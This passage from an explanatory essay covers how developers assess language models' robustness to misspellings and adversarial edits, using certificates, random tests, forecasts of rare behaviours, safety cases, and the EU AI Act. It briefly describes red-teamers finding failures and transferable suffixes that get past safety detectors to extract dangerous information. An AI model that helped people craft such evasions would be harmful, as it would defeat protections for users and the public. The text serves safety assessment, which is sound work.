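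A certificate can also be wrong, as the searches that contradicted certificates for mixture-of-experts models showed. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates how much a small doubt of this kind matters. Suppose that 90% of newly certified aircraft models have an accident probability of at most 10^−7 per flight, but the other 10% turn out much worse, at 10^−2. Someone who takes a flight on a new model, knowing nothing more about it, accepts a risk of up to

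0.9 × 10^−7 + 0.1 × 10^−2 ≈ 10^−3

This is about 10,000 times the certified figure, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the certification. Strigini recommends adding a backup claim that would hold even if the main one were false. If engineers knew that even a wrongly certified model had an accident probability of at most 10^−4, the bound would fall to about 10^−5. Random tests can provide such a backup for a language model's certificate, because their results don't depend on the proof.

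### Do adversarial inputs matter in ordinary use?

A failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and Butler and Finelli treated failures as driven by the environment that supplies the inputs. On this view, an edit that no user will type is irrelevant to safety, and developers should work on common errors instead. The argument is a good one when the system sorts a museum's old catalogue cards, because nobody can now alter the cards to mislead it.

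The argument is weaker for a service with many users. Suppose each query has 100 characters and exactly one of its 9,400 single-character substitutions is harmful. If 1% of queries contain one random substitution, a service that receives 100 million queries a day will get about 106 with a harmful substitution by chance. A company that recommends films could accept that many bad answers a day, but the developer of the dose chatbot probably couldn't.

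Users can also repeat a query. Many systems sample their words at random, so an unedited query that almost always gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* forecasts this risk from the worst queries in a small test. The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p for the worst query by a constant factor, where p is the chance that one answer to a query shows a given unwanted behaviour.

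Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p of the worst query | p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

In this example, a developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably not see the behaviour. Among 100,000 queries, someone would probably find one that triggers it in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

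In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method depends on the highest values following a regular pattern, and Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolating beyond feasible tests applies to it.

The forecast doesn't cover people who learn from each failed attempt, and they need far fewer attempts than chance would suggest. Contractors editing texts for Ziegler and colleagues found failures in minutes that would have taken days to find by random testing. People can also share successful edits, and the suffixes that Liu and colleagues found worked on many new documents.

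People are more likely to search for a perturbation that makes a model fail if they benefit from the failure. A student gains little from finding typos that make a chatbot get arithmetic wrong, so average performance over ordinary typos is the more useful measure. But a job applicant has a reason to look for words that make a screening system approve an application, and someone who wants dangerous instructions has a reason to look for a suffix that gets past a safety detector. In those two cases, the developer needs worst-case evidence, even if fewer than one user in a million tries.

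### Safety cases for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and assessing confidence in them, to part of a case about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The case argues that a model lacks the ability to increase the risk of cyberattacks. The way it combines evidence is relevant to any claim that rests on several tests, though the case has little to do with misspellings.

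If a claim depends on seven components, 95% confidence in the claim requires 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993^7 ≈ 0.95. With 100 components at 99.3% each, confidence in the claim would be only about 50%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the claim needs all of them. Several different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it, as with Strigini's backup claims.

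The individual probabilities are hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues had language models estimate them by playing a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But rewording a question can change a model's answer, so a developer who uses this method should check that the estimates stay the same across different wordings.

In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative opinion of quantitative methods for assessing confidence, and only one had a positive opinion. Even the creators of Assurance 2.0 say the absolute confidence values mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons. For example, a developer could use them to decide whether another search or a better sample of patients' typos would strengthen the case more.

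*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that much of the work on safety cases for AI treats a system as safe because its developer can't find problems with it at release. Feakins and colleagues write that aerospace engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as those for collisions with birds, are only one part of that justification. They also want the safety case for an AI system to continue after release, until the operator retires the system.

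This criticism applies to a safety case that consists of failed searches for harmful edits. For the dose chatbot, a safety engineer would first ask which misspellings could lead to harm, such as those that turn one medicine's name into another's. The developer could then require the chatbot to confirm the medicine's name before giving a dose, test whether this works, and monitor the misspellings that patients actually make. This safeguard may reduce the harm from a wrong answer even if the language model remains just as sensitive to misspellings.

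The criticism applies less to certificates and random tests, which can support a claim without explaining how the developer built the system. But both depend on assumptions about use that can become false after release. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company often builds its product on another company's language model, which may change without notice. If it does, the 30,000 clean tests were run on a model that patients no longer use.

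Lee and colleagues also note that traditional safety cases rely on the same input giving the same output. Language models often lack even this predictability, so developers have to specify whether the claims in a safety case cover one answer or every answer the model might give to the same text. Lee and colleagues also describe comparative arguments, in which developers claim only that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. For the dose chatbot, developers could compare its errors on misspelled questions with those of an existing telephone service. That would be easier to test than a claim of one failure in a billion, but it would justify deployment only if the existing service were acceptably safe.

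The people who decide on deployment also need to understand these limits. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that safety cases list the simplifications they rely on and explain why each is true enough for the decision. One such simplification is that patients make the same typos as the testers. This may be true enough for a claim of one failure in 1,000 queries but far too rough for a claim of one in a million, because at that rate a single unusual misspelling could account for most of the risk.

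### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act has separate requirements that roughly correspond to chance errors and deliberate attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their developers should take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. Average results over realistic typos are relevant to the requirement on errors, and searches and certificates are relevant to the requirement on attacks.

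The article sets no numerical failure rate and does not define the set of edits that a system must withstand. It leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in those for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to the systems covered by Annex I.

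The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment, and its second describes how to use formal methods, which include interval bound propagation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an older standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult. A developer who follows these standards still has to choose which edits to cover and how many failures to tolerate, and the safety case has to justify both choices for the people who will use the system.
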